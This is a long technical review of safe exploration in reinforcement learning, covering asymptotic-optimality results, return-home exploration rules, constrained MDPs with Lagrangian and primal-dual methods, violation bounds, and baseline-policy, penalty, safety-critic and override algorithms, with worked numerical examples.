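The theorem does not limit how long the agent might survive. It would hold even if the agent made its dangerous attempts only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because there would still be infinitely many of them. With a 0.1 percent chance of destruction per attempt, the agent's total risk would be about 2 percent over the first million steps and 3 percent over the first billion. The risk would reach 50 percent only after 693 attempts, the last of them at step 2^692, which no physical machine will reach. The grid experiment shows that actual exploration rules can get an agent into a trap far sooner, but how soon depends on the rule and the density of traps, and the theorem does not predict it.

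The class of environments is also extremely broad. The proof of the lemma requires the agent to treat as possible an environment where three jumps do nothing and the fourth leads to heaven. In a Markov decision process, the same action in the same state always has the same chances, so failed jumps count as evidence against the next one. The danger remains, though, because an untried action may still lead to heaven or to a trap, and an agent that has to be asymptotically optimal in every Markov decision process must try it at least once if it keeps getting the opportunity. To protect the agent, its designers have to exclude the hypothesis that the dangerous action leads to heaven, which requires knowing something about the action.

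Cohen and colleagues defend using a broad class of environments. They argue that the real world is not a small set of fully visible states, and that a result that held only in such settings might stop mattering as AI improves. But Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Their proof uses an environment that runs the same program as the agent, predicts the agent's next action and rewards only the other actions. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to make asymptotic optimality in all environments the goal, but it is not a forecast about any ordinary deterministic program.

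The conclusion's second alternative, that the agent "loses the ability to reach destruction", can be harmless, as when engineers have blocked every way to reach it. The word "incapacitated" fits an agent with broad abilities in the real world, where almost any useful capacity could also be used for self-destruction. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word doesn't fit a chess program.

The paper's strongest point may be its comparison with regret. Researchers already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that have them. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, since the agent only has to do as well as it can from wherever it has ended up, but an agent that meets it is still doomed in those environments.

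### Is asymptotic safety the best available?

In the post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Cohen asked whether designers can aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit. Suppose an agent correctly learns from evidence what people value. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a tiny chance that they will write exactly that sequence. So no such agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. In the limit, the agent should have enough data to cope with the occasional flipped bit. Cohen was willing to accept this risk and raised it only to ask which formal guarantee is worth pursuing.

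The argument rules out only a probability of exactly 1 of never making an irreversible mistake. It allows a lifetime risk of one in a trillion, which almost anyone would accept. One commenter adds that an agent with more data would probably need more false evidence to change its mind. If so, the risk per step could fall fast enough to keep the total small, as it does under the 1/t² schedule after a long head start.

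Another commenter objects to the title and suggests a finite-time bound, under which the agent is close to optimal by a certain time with high probability. The commenter expects such bounds to be available in Markov decision processes but probably not in general environments, and says they have not checked the results. Such a bound is stronger than a guarantee about the limit, but it leaves open how much harm the agent does before that time. A regret bound that counts losses from the first step, including those from traps, comes closer to what Cohen wanted. The replies point to delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand a decision to an advisor, as a method with such a regret bound.

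One proposal addresses reversibility by assuming a baseline policy that never strays so far from the ideal course that getting back would take too long. One objection is that this is usually impossible in the real world. The reply is that most superficially reasonable actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption holds approximately, and the guarantee would be as good as the approximation.

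The reply seems right about daily life, where people try new restaurants and new routes to work without much danger. But it assumes that the agent tries only "reasonable" actions, which isn't true of an agent covered by the Try Everything lemma. An agent that restricts itself to reasonable actions gives up asymptotic optimality in the broad sense, and it also needs a way to recognise, before acting, which actions it can undo.

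### Exploring only where the agent can get back

Moldovan and Abbeel worked out such a test. They start from how people learn dangerous skills. A beginner with a model helicopter repeatedly lifts it slightly off the ground and sets it down, staying low enough to land safely just by switching off the engine. A skier avoids a slope that leads into a valley with no lift.

Their rule applies to an agent that has a home state and a set of beliefs about how the environment works. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random moment T, when it is in state S_T. The agent's exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy for which

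expected chance of getting home from S_T ≥ δ

where the expectation covers both the agent's beliefs and the randomness of its journey. The designer chooses δ, called the safety level. Among the δ-safe policies, the agent then picks the one that explores best. In an ergodic environment every policy is δ-safe, so the rule costs nothing there.

Simpler definitions fail, and Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample for each of three:

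- A list of safe states and actions is not enough, because the risk depends on how often the agent uses them. If a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing at each crossing, two crossings are 98 percent safe but a hundred are only 37 percent safe.
- It is not enough to know that some way back exists. If the way back is equally likely to be on the left or on the right and a wrong turn is fatal, the agent has only a 50 percent chance of returning.
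- Averaging over the possibilities is not enough either. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. The average model has a gate that opens on half of all tries, so an agent that relies on it expects to get through eventually. In reality, there is a 50 percent chance that it never will.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known and probably none exists. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is quick to check. They use the average model but subtract a penalty wherever the agent is uncertain, so the estimate never overstates the chance of return. The algorithm first finds the best return policy from every state, then looks for the most informative exploration policy that keeps the estimated chance of return above δ. The agent takes one step, updates its beliefs and plans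 again.

In one test, the squares of a grid have random heights from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares. At one point, moving east would prevent the agent from returning if a hidden square has one particular height out of the five possible, so the move is 80 percent safe. The agent avoids the move when δ = 1 but makes it when δ is low enough. The penalty doubles the estimated chance of failure here, which makes the method overcautious.

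In a second test, a simulated rover explored a two-kilometre by one-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. Moldovan and Abbeel used entropy to measure how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed.

| Required chance of return | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
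| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The rover without a safety rule learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that required a 98 percent chance of return but relied on the plain average model did just as badly. So where there are traps, caution can improve exploration as well as safety, and the same happened in randomly generated grids. Among the safe settings, accepting more risk yielded more information. However, the Mars figures come from a single stretch of terrain, and operators of a real rover costing billions would be unlikely to accept a 70 percent chance of return.

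The safety level also applies to each plan rather than to the whole run, because the algorithm replans after every step with the current state as home. If an agent used a full 2 percent allowance 100 times, it would have only a 13 percent chance of never getting stuck.

A learner that can always return to where it was may still do harm. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested avoiding unsafe steps and being able to return as separate requirements on a smaller patch of simulated Martian ground. A rover that only avoided unsafe steps soon reached a place with no safe path onward. A rover that checked only whether it could return treated every place as reachable and explored unsafely. The method that combined both requirements covered more than 80 percent of the area it could safely reach. The ability to return is an even weaker safeguard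 when the harm falls on someone else, because the drug-choosing program could permanently injure one patient after another and still pass a test of return.

The rule also needs information about places the agent has not visited. The rover gets this information from orbital maps and from height measurements taken at a distance. Moldovan and Abbeel say that learning about actions before taking them is critical for safety. In the room with two doors, the agent has no such information and cannot return through either door. If it follows the rule, it stays in the room, so it avoids the trap but never reaches heaven.

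## Counting constraint violations over a whole learning run

A rover that can always get home may still damage whatever it drives over on the way. To control harm of this kind, designers can measure it separately from the reward and set a limit on it. The standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, in which every action has a cost as well as a reward. The agent's task is to

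maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ τ

where V_r(π) is the expected total reward of an episode under policy π, V_c(π) is the expected total cost, and τ is the limit. A problem can have several costs, such as collisions and energy use, each with its own limit. In this model, a policy is *safe* if its expected cost is within the limit, and its *constraint violation* is the amount by which it goes over.

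Suppose a delivery robot makes one trip per episode. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and causes two scrapes on average, while the slow route earns 4 and causes none. If the limit is an average of one scrape per trip, the best policy is to choose the route by a coin toss before each trip, which gives an average reward of 7 and an average of one scrape.

### A price on cost

The *Lagrangian* method replaces the limit with a price λ on cost. It looks for a policy that maximises

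L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ[V_c(π) − τ]

At a fixed price, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each action's reward is r − λc. After each episode k, the method adjusts the price:

λ_{k+1} = max{0, λ_k + η[V_c(π_k) − τ]}

Here η is a step size. The price rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Assume the robot knows the average reward and cost of both routes, starts with a multiplier λ of zero, uses a step size of 0.4 and always takes the route that is better at the current λ. The fast route is worth 10 − 2λ and the slow one 4, so the robot prefers the fast route until λ passes 3. It takes the fast route for eight trips, which raises λ to 3.2. On the ninth trip it takes the slow route and λ drops to 2.8, so it returns to the fast route on the tenth and keeps alternating from then on.

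On average, the robot does come to respect the limit. The update rule implies that V_c(π_k) − τ is never more than (λ_{k+1} − λ_k)/η. When we add this up over K episodes, all the prices in between cancel:

Σ [V_c(π_k) − τ] ≤ (λ_{K+1} − λ_1)/η

The price can't grow forever, because a high price makes the cautious route more attractive. In this example it never exceeds 3.2, so the sum never exceeds 8. The average cost over K trips is therefore at most 1 + 8/K, although the cost of an individual trip never settles at 1.

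Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the method behaves this way in general. The *mixture* policy, which picks one of the past policies at random, converges to an optimal safe policy, while the individual policies can keep oscillating around it. A converged-policy analysis of the mixture would describe a robot that scrapes something once per trip on average, but the robot on the street switches between a policy with a cost of 2 and one with a cost of 0.

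A smaller step size doesn't stop the swings. With a step size of 0.04, the robot takes the fast route about 75 times before the Lagrange multiplier reaches 3, and then alternates as before. Many practical versions are *primal-dual*, which means they adjust the policy slightly after each episode instead of computing the best response to the current multiplier. In simulations of both kinds of algorithm, Müller and colleagues found that the step size affected how fast the policies swung but not how far.

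### Two ways to count

The sum in the previous formula is *signed*, so a cautious episode subtracts from it. The alternative is to add up only the positive parts:

Σ max{0, V_c(π_k) − τ}

Over any even number K of trips after the robot starts alternating, the signed sum is 0, because each excess of 1 cancels a shortfall of 1. The positive sum is K/2. The signed regret is also 0, because the fast route earns 3 more than the best safe policy and the slow route earns 3 less. The signed measures therefore don't reveal that the robot breaks the limit on every other trip.

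Researchers call the signed measures *weak* and the positive ones *strong*. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, argue that weak measures are unacceptable for most real applications. A self-driving car cannot make up for earlier crashes by being extra careful later. A signed count does suit some costs, such as fuel under a monthly budget, where spending less one day makes up for spending more on another. It does not suit injuries to different people, because a safe day does not make up for a day when someone was hurt.

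*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) warns that the notions of safety in this literature are not interchangeable, and that last-iterate convergence concerns the policy returned for deployment, not the whole path of learning. A method whose policies converge may still have violated the constraint many times during learning.

### What a bound of order √K permits

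Stradi and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Efroni and co-authors with the first method that keeps the positive sum sublinear in a general CMDP. The method achieves a bound of order √K but is very slow in practice because it has to solve a large linear program. Efroni and co-authors could bound only the signed sum for the faster primal-dual methods. Müller and colleagues then proved a positive-sum bound of order K^0.93 for a primal-dual method, and Stradi and colleagues lowered that bound to order √K.

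The table shows what these rates mean for a single constraint, with all constants and logarithmic factors left out.

| Episodes K | Total violation, √K | Average per episode | Total violation, K^0.93 | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 72 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 5,200 | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 380,000 | 0.38 |

As with sublinear regret, the average violation falls while the total may keep growing. If each unit of violation is an extra injury, the table's middle row allows 100 extra injuries and its last row 1,000.

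The bound also restricts how often the agent can be far over the limit. If the positive sum is at most B, no more than B/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. For ε = 0.1, a √K bound allows 1,000 such episodes out of 10,000, or 10,000 out of a million, and they could happen at any point in the run. At the K^0.93 rate, the number allowed is larger than the total number of episodes until K reaches roughly 10^14. Müller and colleagues say that their method does better in simulations than their theory suggests, though they had to choose its settings by experiment to see this.

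Their method reduces the swings by adding a small bonus for randomness in the policy and pulling the penalty weight slightly towards zero at each update. The delivery robot would then respond to a small rise in the penalty weight by choosing the fast route slightly less often instead of abandoning it, so it could settle close to the coin toss. In a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the standard primal-dual method kept violating the constraint indefinitely, while the modified version converged to a safe policy. The standard method did better on the signed measures.

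Stradi and colleagues use a penalty weight with two values. It is zero if an optimistic estimate puts the policy's cost within the limit, and (L + 1)/ρ otherwise, where L is the number of steps in an episode and ρ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay under the limit. At the higher weight, exceeding the limit is never worthwhile. An agent that exceeds it by x could get back to the limit by using the safest policy in a fraction x/(x + ρ) of episodes. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so this would lower its reward by at most Lx/ρ, which is less than the penalty of (L + 1)x/ρ for the violation. The agent has to know ρ in advance.

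None of these methods keeps the agent safe in every episode. Müller and colleagues point out that exploring an unknown CMDP without violations is impossible unless one makes further assumptions, for the same reason as in the room with two doors.

### Zero violation with a safe baseline policy

Analyses usually also assume a *safe baseline policy*, one known to satisfy the constraint before learning starts. Its *slack* is the margin by which it stays under the limit. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that an agent with a baseline policy of known, positive slack can, with high probability, learn without ever violating the constraint, and its regret still grows only as √K.

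Their method is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The limit is 1 per episode, and the baseline policy's expected cost is 0.4. In each episode, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It estimates the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from its data so far. Each estimate has a margin of error that shrinks with the square root of the number of tries.
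2. It raises every reward estimate by a multiple of the margin, an exploration bonus like the one in Jin and colleagues' method. It raises every cost estimate too, so that rarely tried actions look dangerous.
3. It calculates the baseline policy's cost from the raised estimates. If the result is 0.7 or more (halfway between 0.4 and 1), it runs the baseline policy for the episode.
4. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose raised cost is at most 1 and runs the one with the highest raised reward.

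If the baseline policy has an estimated cost of 0.4 and a margin of 0.5, its raised cost is 0.9 and the agent keeps running it. The agent can start to explore once the margin is below 0.3. It cannot run a new policy with an estimated cost of 0.6 if that policy's margin is 0.5, but it can if the margin is 0.3.

With high probability, all the margins of error are valid throughout the run. When they are, no policy's true cost is higher than its raised cost, so every policy that passes the test in step 4 is safe.

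It is harder to show that the agent also learns well, because the best safe policy may fail the test at first. But some mixture of that policy and the baseline will pass. Liu and colleagues make the reward bonus large enough for such a mixture to look at least as good as the best safe policy really is. This draws the agent towards the actions it needs to learn about, as far as the test allows.

This safety costs reward. Compared with an earlier method that allows √K violation, the regret bound is larger by a factor of the episode length divided by the slack, or about 17 in the example. The agent may also spend a long time on the baseline policy before it explores. For slack of 1 or less, the bound on this period is of order

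H⁴S³A / slack²

for H steps, S states and A actions. With ten steps, ten states, four actions and a slack of 0.6, this is about 110 million episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. The actual number could be far lower, since this is a worst-case bound, but its dependence on slack is steep. Halving the slack makes it four times as long.

### When no safe policy is known

Liu and colleagues have a second method for an agent that knows a safe policy exists and knows its constraint cost, but doesn't know the policy itself. The method applies a penalty weight to the constraint and aims below the limit by a margin that shrinks over time, roughly as 1/√k. Early on, the margin makes the penalty weight rise faster. With high probability, the total violation then stays below a constant, however long the run.

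The total is a signed sum, set to zero if negative, so later caution can cancel earlier harm. The proof depends on this cancellation, since it uses the accumulated margins to offset the agent's errors during learning. The alternating delivery robot would pass the same test because its signed total never exceeds 8. Liu and colleagues note that the method violates constraints during the initial episodes. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) also uses shrinking safety margins, but it counts only positive parts and obtains a nearly constant total.

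In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Li, Shu and colleagues confine the violations to a separate stage at the start, called the *estimation phase*. The paper deals with agents that balance several rewards, but its treatment of safety doesn't depend on that. During the estimation phase, one learning algorithm looks for policies with lower cost, while another shifts weight towards whichever constraint the policies satisfy least well. The phase ends when the total observed costs are far enough below their limits to show, despite random variation, that the policies are safe on average. The agent then uses a random mixture of all the policies from this phase as its baseline.

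With high probability, every policy the agent runs after the phase is safe, so the positive sum over the whole run is at most the length of the phase times the largest possible violation in an episode. The sum would reach this bound if every episode in the phase had the largest possible violation. The theorem therefore guarantees that the dangerous period ends, but not that the violations during it are small. In the ten-state example, with 0.6 as the largest slack of any policy, the phase could last on the order of 11 million episodes.

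The new baseline is also safe only on average. For each episode, it picks one policy at random from the estimation phase, and the mixture counts as safe because its average cost is low enough. Some of those policies may be well over the limit, so an agent can still run an unsafe policy from time to time after it is counted as no longer violating its constraints.

### Rare disasters within an expected-cost limit

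The same problem affects every CMDP whose limit applies to the expected cost of an episode. In the ten-step example, a policy satisfies the limit of 1 if it has a cost of 10 in one episode out of ten and no cost in the others. If a cost of 1 stands for a fatal crash that ends the episode, a limit of 0.01 allows a 1 percent chance of a crash in each episode. Over 1,000 episodes, an agent that used the full allowance would never violate the constraint, but its chance of avoiding a crash would be about 0.004 percent.

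*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) counts violations at every step. A state is unsafe if its cost exceeds a threshold. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the excess is added to the total, and nothing can offset it. A policy is acceptable only if it has no chance of reaching an unsafe state.

An agent that meets this standard has to look ahead, because a car going too fast near a bend may already be unable to stay on the road. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the last step of the episode. It marks a state as potentially unsafe if every action there has some chance of leading to a state already marked. In the remaining states, the agent chooses only among actions that are not known to lead to marked states.

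The agent starts with no safe baseline policy, so it treats every state as safe until it has evidence otherwise. This is the opposite of Liu and colleagues' pessimism about cost. A pessimistic agent with no baseline would have no action it could trust. This optimistic agent instead learns which states are unsafe by entering them. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that zero violation is impossible without prior knowledge.

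Their main bound on the total is of order √(ST), plus a term that doesn't depend on T, where S is the number of states and T is the number of steps in the run. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on √(ST) in general. States that are only slightly unsafe cause the difficulty, because they take many visits to identify. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed gap, the total stays below a constant. This resembles the cliff grid, where an agent that never explored at random stopped falling after eleven falls, because each fall was unmistakable.

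The constant can still be large. It is of order S/gap + S²AH², which is about 40,000 for ten states (S), four actions (A), ten steps per episode (H) and a gap of 0.1. Each episode can add at most 10 to the total, so in this example the bound is uninformative for roughly the first 4,000 episodes.

### Where the assumptions fail

*Learning When Not to Learn* points out that proofs of zero violation generally assume that the harm in any one step has a known upper bound and that the baseline policy has a known amount of slack. Together, these assumptions let the agent explore aggressively with some known probability.

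Li and colleagues' algorithm for an agent that already has a baseline policy shows how this works. Before the first episode, the agent draws at random between the baseline and a policy that picks every action at random. In the ten-step example, the random policy could cost up to 10, so the agent may run it with a probability of 6.25 percent:

0.9375 × 0.4 + 0.0625 × 10 = 1

The expected cost is exactly at the limit even in the worst case, so the first episode counts as safe. But in one run out of sixteen, the agent starts by acting completely at random.

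This calculation depends on the ceiling of 10. If the untested policy could do 1,000 units of harm, the agent could run it with a probability of only 0.06 percent, and if it could do a million, less than one time in a million. If there is no ceiling, no probability above zero is small enough. *Learning When Not to Learn* proves a similar result for an agent that can do more harm in less familiar situations. If the average unfamiliarity is infinite, any algorithm that acts in the first round with a fixed probability above zero has infinite expected regret in the worst case. The paper's solution is to let the agent abstain when a situation is too unfamiliar.

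Physical damage always has some upper limit, so an infinite average may seem artificial. Assuming such a limit is reasonable for a robot that scrapes walls, because the limit is low. But if a system could contaminate a city's water supply, the limit is so high that the agent could hardly ever try anything new, and the theorem would be of little use even though its assumption is true.

The need to know the slack in advance is easier to relax. Li and colleagues show that if the agent has a safe baseline policy but doesn't know its cost, it can run that policy until it has measured the slack and still have zero violation. For the ten-step example, with a run of a million episodes and a 5 percent chance of failure, their formula gives at most about 40,000 episodes of measurement. Lowering the chance of failure to one in a million raises that limit by only about 60 percent.

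But the method needs slack throughout the run. A hospital whose standard treatment already causes as many side effects as the rules allow has no slack, so the method cannot explore. A cautious driving program, which Li and colleagues suggest as a natural baseline, may have plenty of slack on dry roads and none on ice. These theorems assume that the costs and transition probabilities follow the same rules for the whole run, so they don't cover a change from dry roads to ice unless the weather is part of the state.

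A very strict limit also leaves very little slack. With a limit of one in a million per episode, which keeps the total risk of a fatal crash under 1 percent for 10,000 episodes, no policy can have more than one in a million of slack. In the ten-state example, Liu and colleagues' bound on the time spent running the baseline policy then rises to about 4 × 10^19 episodes. A sharper analysis of rare events might reduce this enormously, but without other evidence, confirming that the baseline meets the limit would still take about three million episodes without a crash.

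## Methods that restrict every policy tried during learning

Liu and colleagues' zero-violation method counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. A car that steers by camera almost never sees the same image twice, so its counts would stay near zero. Such an agent has to judge danger in situations it has never encountered. Researchers have tried four approaches: growing a set of safe policies, inflating the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, overriding the learner when it proposes a dangerous action, and keeping a cautious policy as a fallback. The fallback experiments are from 2026. The others date from 2020 to 2024 and are no longer current, though newer methods still use their ideas.

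### Growing a set of safe policies

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that starts with a few policies known to be safe and adds to them as it learns. Its model predicts the next state from the current state and action, with an error bar around each prediction. For small problems the model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose error bars are narrow near past data and wide far from it.

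The theory requires the model to be *well calibrated*, meaning that with high probability the system's true behaviour lies inside the model's error bars everywhere and in every episode. It also requires the system's behaviour to vary smoothly, so that the agent can learn something about slightly higher speeds by driving at one speed.

The agent works out what its safe policies would cost under the worst model that fits inside the error bars. A new policy may join the set if

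worst-case cost of a policy in the set + distance to the new policy ≤ limit

The distance between two policies grows with the difference between their actions and is large enough to cover any difference in their costs. Suppose the cost limit is 1, and a safe policy that drives at 2 metres per second has a worst-case cost of 0.7. A policy that drives at 3 metres per second is at a distance of 0.4 from it. The sum is 1.1, which exceeds the limit, so the agent may not try the faster policy yet. More driving at the lower speed narrows the error bars on the safe policy's cost. Once its worst-case cost has dropped to 0.5, the sum is 0.9 and the faster policy joins the set of policies the agent may try.

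An agent that only pursued reward might never collect the data it needs to identify more policies as safe. ActSafe therefore ignores the reward for a fixed number of episodes and runs whichever safe policy passes through the situations where uncertainty is greatest. It then looks for the most rewarding policy in the enlarged set of safe policies.

A theorem by As and colleagues guarantees, with high probability, that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The final policy is close to the best one that can be reached from the starting set by small steps through safe policies. A better policy may be unreachable if every path to it crosses a dangerous region. The number of exploratory episodes the theorem requires grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by about 64 or more.

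In two small simulated tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety penalties. A version that used the model's average prediction instead of the worst case did incur them.

Gaussian processes are hard to scale to camera images. For those tasks, As and colleagues used several neural networks and estimated uncertainty from the disagreement between them. Networks with random starting weights cannot predict danger, so the agent first had a warm-up of 200,000 steps, less than 5 percent of its data, with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. After that, it still violated the constraints in simulated navigation tasks, but far less than competing algorithms did.

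Like Li and colleagues' estimation phase, the warm-up is an unsafe period that comes before the safe one. As and colleagues suggest that a real agent could go through the warm-up in a controlled, supervised setting. Afterwards, the theorem applies only if the networks' disagreement is a calibrated error bar, which the training method does not ensure.

### Inflating the cost of the unfamiliar

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that plans with a learned model and adds a penalty to the predicted cost of each action. If the penalty is always at least as large as the effect of the model's errors, every policy whose predicted cost plus penalty is within the limit is safe in reality. The method does not assume a starting set of safe policies.

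For problems with finitely many states and actions, they give a formula for a large enough allowance for error:

u = √[ S/(8n) × ln(4KSA/δ) ]

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of times the agent has tried this action in this state, K is the number of training episodes, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With this allowance, all the policies the planner produces during training are safe with probability 1 − δ.

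The formula is very conservative. For a grid of 64 squares with four actions, 30 rounds of training and a 5 percent chance of failure, u is about √(107/n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a given square. Since u bounds a measure of error that never exceeds 1, it is uninformative until n exceeds 107. Ma and colleagues tested their method on grids of this size with 500 steps per round. Over 30 rounds, that is 15,000 steps, or an average of about 59 tries of each action in each square. They acknowledge that the penalty can be so large that no policy passes. The guarantee also excludes the first data, which the agent collects by acting at random.

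In practice they use a penalty of κ/√n and adjust κ after each episode:

κ ← κ + α × (actual cost − limit)

κ resembles the Lagrangian method's multiplier on cost, but it multiplies the agent's uncertainty, so its effect fades as data accumulate. Suppose the limit is 10, a policy's predicted cost is 8, and its total uncertainty is 4. With κ = 0.5, the inflated cost is 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 10, and the agent may run the policy. If the actual cost is 13 and α is 0.1, κ rises by 0.1 × (13 − 10) to 0.8. The inflated cost would now be 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 11.2, so the agent would have to choose another policy. κ rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, and it falls whenever the agent stays below the limit, which allows more risk.

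In 100 randomly generated grids, this adaptive version never violated the limit. Without a penalty, the agent ended close to the best possible reward but violated the limit more often than any other version.

Ma and colleagues then used two larger simulations with episodes of 1,000 steps. In HalfCheetah, a robot runs under a speed limit set at half the speed of an unconstrained expert. In Car-Racing, the agent sees the track as an image and must never skid. The table compares the adaptive penalty with two methods that do not learn a model: PPO-Lagrangian, which penalizes constraint violations, and FOCOPS, which adjusts each policy update to satisfy the constraint.

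| Task | Method | Training episodes | Final reward | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Adaptive penalty | 100 | 1,456 | 1.7 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 1,437 | 108 |
| HalfCheetah | FOCOPS | 1,000 | 1,591 | 203 |
| Car-Racing | Adaptive penalty | 200 | 21.7 | 93 |
| Car-Racing | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | −3.2 | 101 |
| Car-Racing | FOCOPS | 1,000 | 23.4 | 581 |

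The HalfCheetah result is good, but the task is easy to do safely early in training because the robot can't break the speed limit until it learns to run. The two competing methods had no violations in their first 100 episodes. In Car-Racing, an untrained policy makes the car skid immediately. The adaptive penalty broke the limit in nearly half of its episodes there, while FOCOPS broke it in 172 of its first 200.

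Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) needed even less prior knowledge in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*. Their agent has no model of the environment and no list of dangerous states. It receives only a signal when it has failed, for example when a walking robot has fallen over. They acknowledge that it therefore has to fail a few times to learn.

The agent uses these signals to train a *safety critic*, a neural network that estimates the chance that an action will lead to failure. Training pushes the estimate up for actions the current policy would choose and down for actions in the agent's records, so the estimate tends to be too high for actions the agent has not tried. Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks whether the critic's estimate is below a threshold. If not, it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with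 the lowest estimate.

The threshold depends on the recent failure rate:

threshold = (1 − γ) × (accepted failure rate − recent failure rate)

With γ = 0.99, an accepted rate of 3 percent and a recent rate of 1 percent, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate is 5 percent, the threshold is negative and no action can pass. The agent then always takes whichever of its drawn actions looks least dangerous, so the method is most cautious just after a period of frequent failures.

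Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how much each update may change the policy and prove an upper bound on the failure rate after every update. The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and an update limit of 0.01, it contains an allowance of 1,400 times the largest change in risk in any one state. A change of 0.1 percentage points would raise this allowance above 1, the maximum possible probability. The bound is useful only if the critic overestimates danger enough to cancel the allowance.

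In simulated tasks such as pushing an upright block across a table without toppling it, the method reduced the failure rate by up to 50 percent compared with earlier methods. Even with the accepted failure rate set to zero, it failed quite a few times early on, when the critic was still inaccurate. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

### Overriding the learner

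A different approach lets the learner propose any action and replaces those that look too dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) describes one version, called SAILR. It requires a safe baseline, called the backup policy, and an estimate of the chance of failure if that policy takes over after a given action. The designer must also know which states count as failures. The backup policy needs to be safe only when run from the starting state, and it need not earn much reward.

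SAILR overrides an action if

estimated risk of the action − estimated risk of the baseline's own choice > η

where η is a threshold. Suppose η is zero and the baseline policy brings a walking robot to a stop. On firm ground, a long stride has a 5 percent chance of ending in a fall and stopping has a 1 percent chance, so the baseline takes over. On ice, the stride and the stop both have a 30 percent chance, and the robot may take the stride. A rule that rejected every action with a risk above 5 percent would always intervene on ice, where the baseline is no help.

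When the threshold η is zero and the estimates are exact, the supervised learner is at least as safe as the baseline, whatever it proposes. Wagener and colleagues prove that a positive threshold adds at most η/(1 − γ) to the chance of failure. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 times η, so a threshold of 0.0001 adds up to one percentage point, while at 0.01 the bound reaches 100 percentage points and guarantees nothing. Estimation errors are magnified in a similar way, and an error of 0.0001 can add about two percentage points. Neural networks are rarely that accurate in states they have hardly seen.

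The override can also use *predictive control*, in which a planner simulates several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. In the *chance-constrained* version, the planner rejects plans whose probability of failure exceeds a limit. Wagener and colleagues show that planning k steps ahead with exact knowledge of the system multiplies one kind of error in the risk estimates by γ^k. With γ = 0.99, ten steps remove about 10 percent of this error and a hundred steps remove 63 percent. As and colleagues object that predictive control requires a lot of computation to run in real time and is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

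In simulated robot tasks, according to Wagener and colleagues, SAILR had only a small fraction of the unsafe training runs of standard methods.

### A cautious policy as a fallback

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine several of these ideas in an algorithm called SOOPER. Its safe baseline policy comes from a simulator or from old data. Like ActSafe, the algorithm uses a model with calibrated error bars and assumes that the system is smooth. At each step, leaving out discounting, the agent may take the action it prefers if

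cost so far + pessimistic cost of this action followed by the baseline policy < limit

Otherwise, the baseline chooses the action. The pessimistic cost includes an extra charge for uncertainty, much like the penalty of Ma and colleagues.

Suppose the cost limit for an episode is 10 and a car has incurred a cost of 4 so far. The pessimistic estimate of the cost of overtaking and then following the baseline is 5. The total would be 9, so the car may overtake. Later, the car's cost has reached 6, and the pessimistic estimate for the next risky move is also 5. The total would be 11, so the car follows the baseline instead.

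This test is easier to pass than the one in Liu and colleagues' method, which runs the baseline for whole episodes until the agent can certify a complete new policy. SOOPER has to certify only one new action at a time, because the baseline can handle the rest of the episode. A car can therefore try a new action at the first corner even if it can't yet drive a whole lap safely without the baseline.

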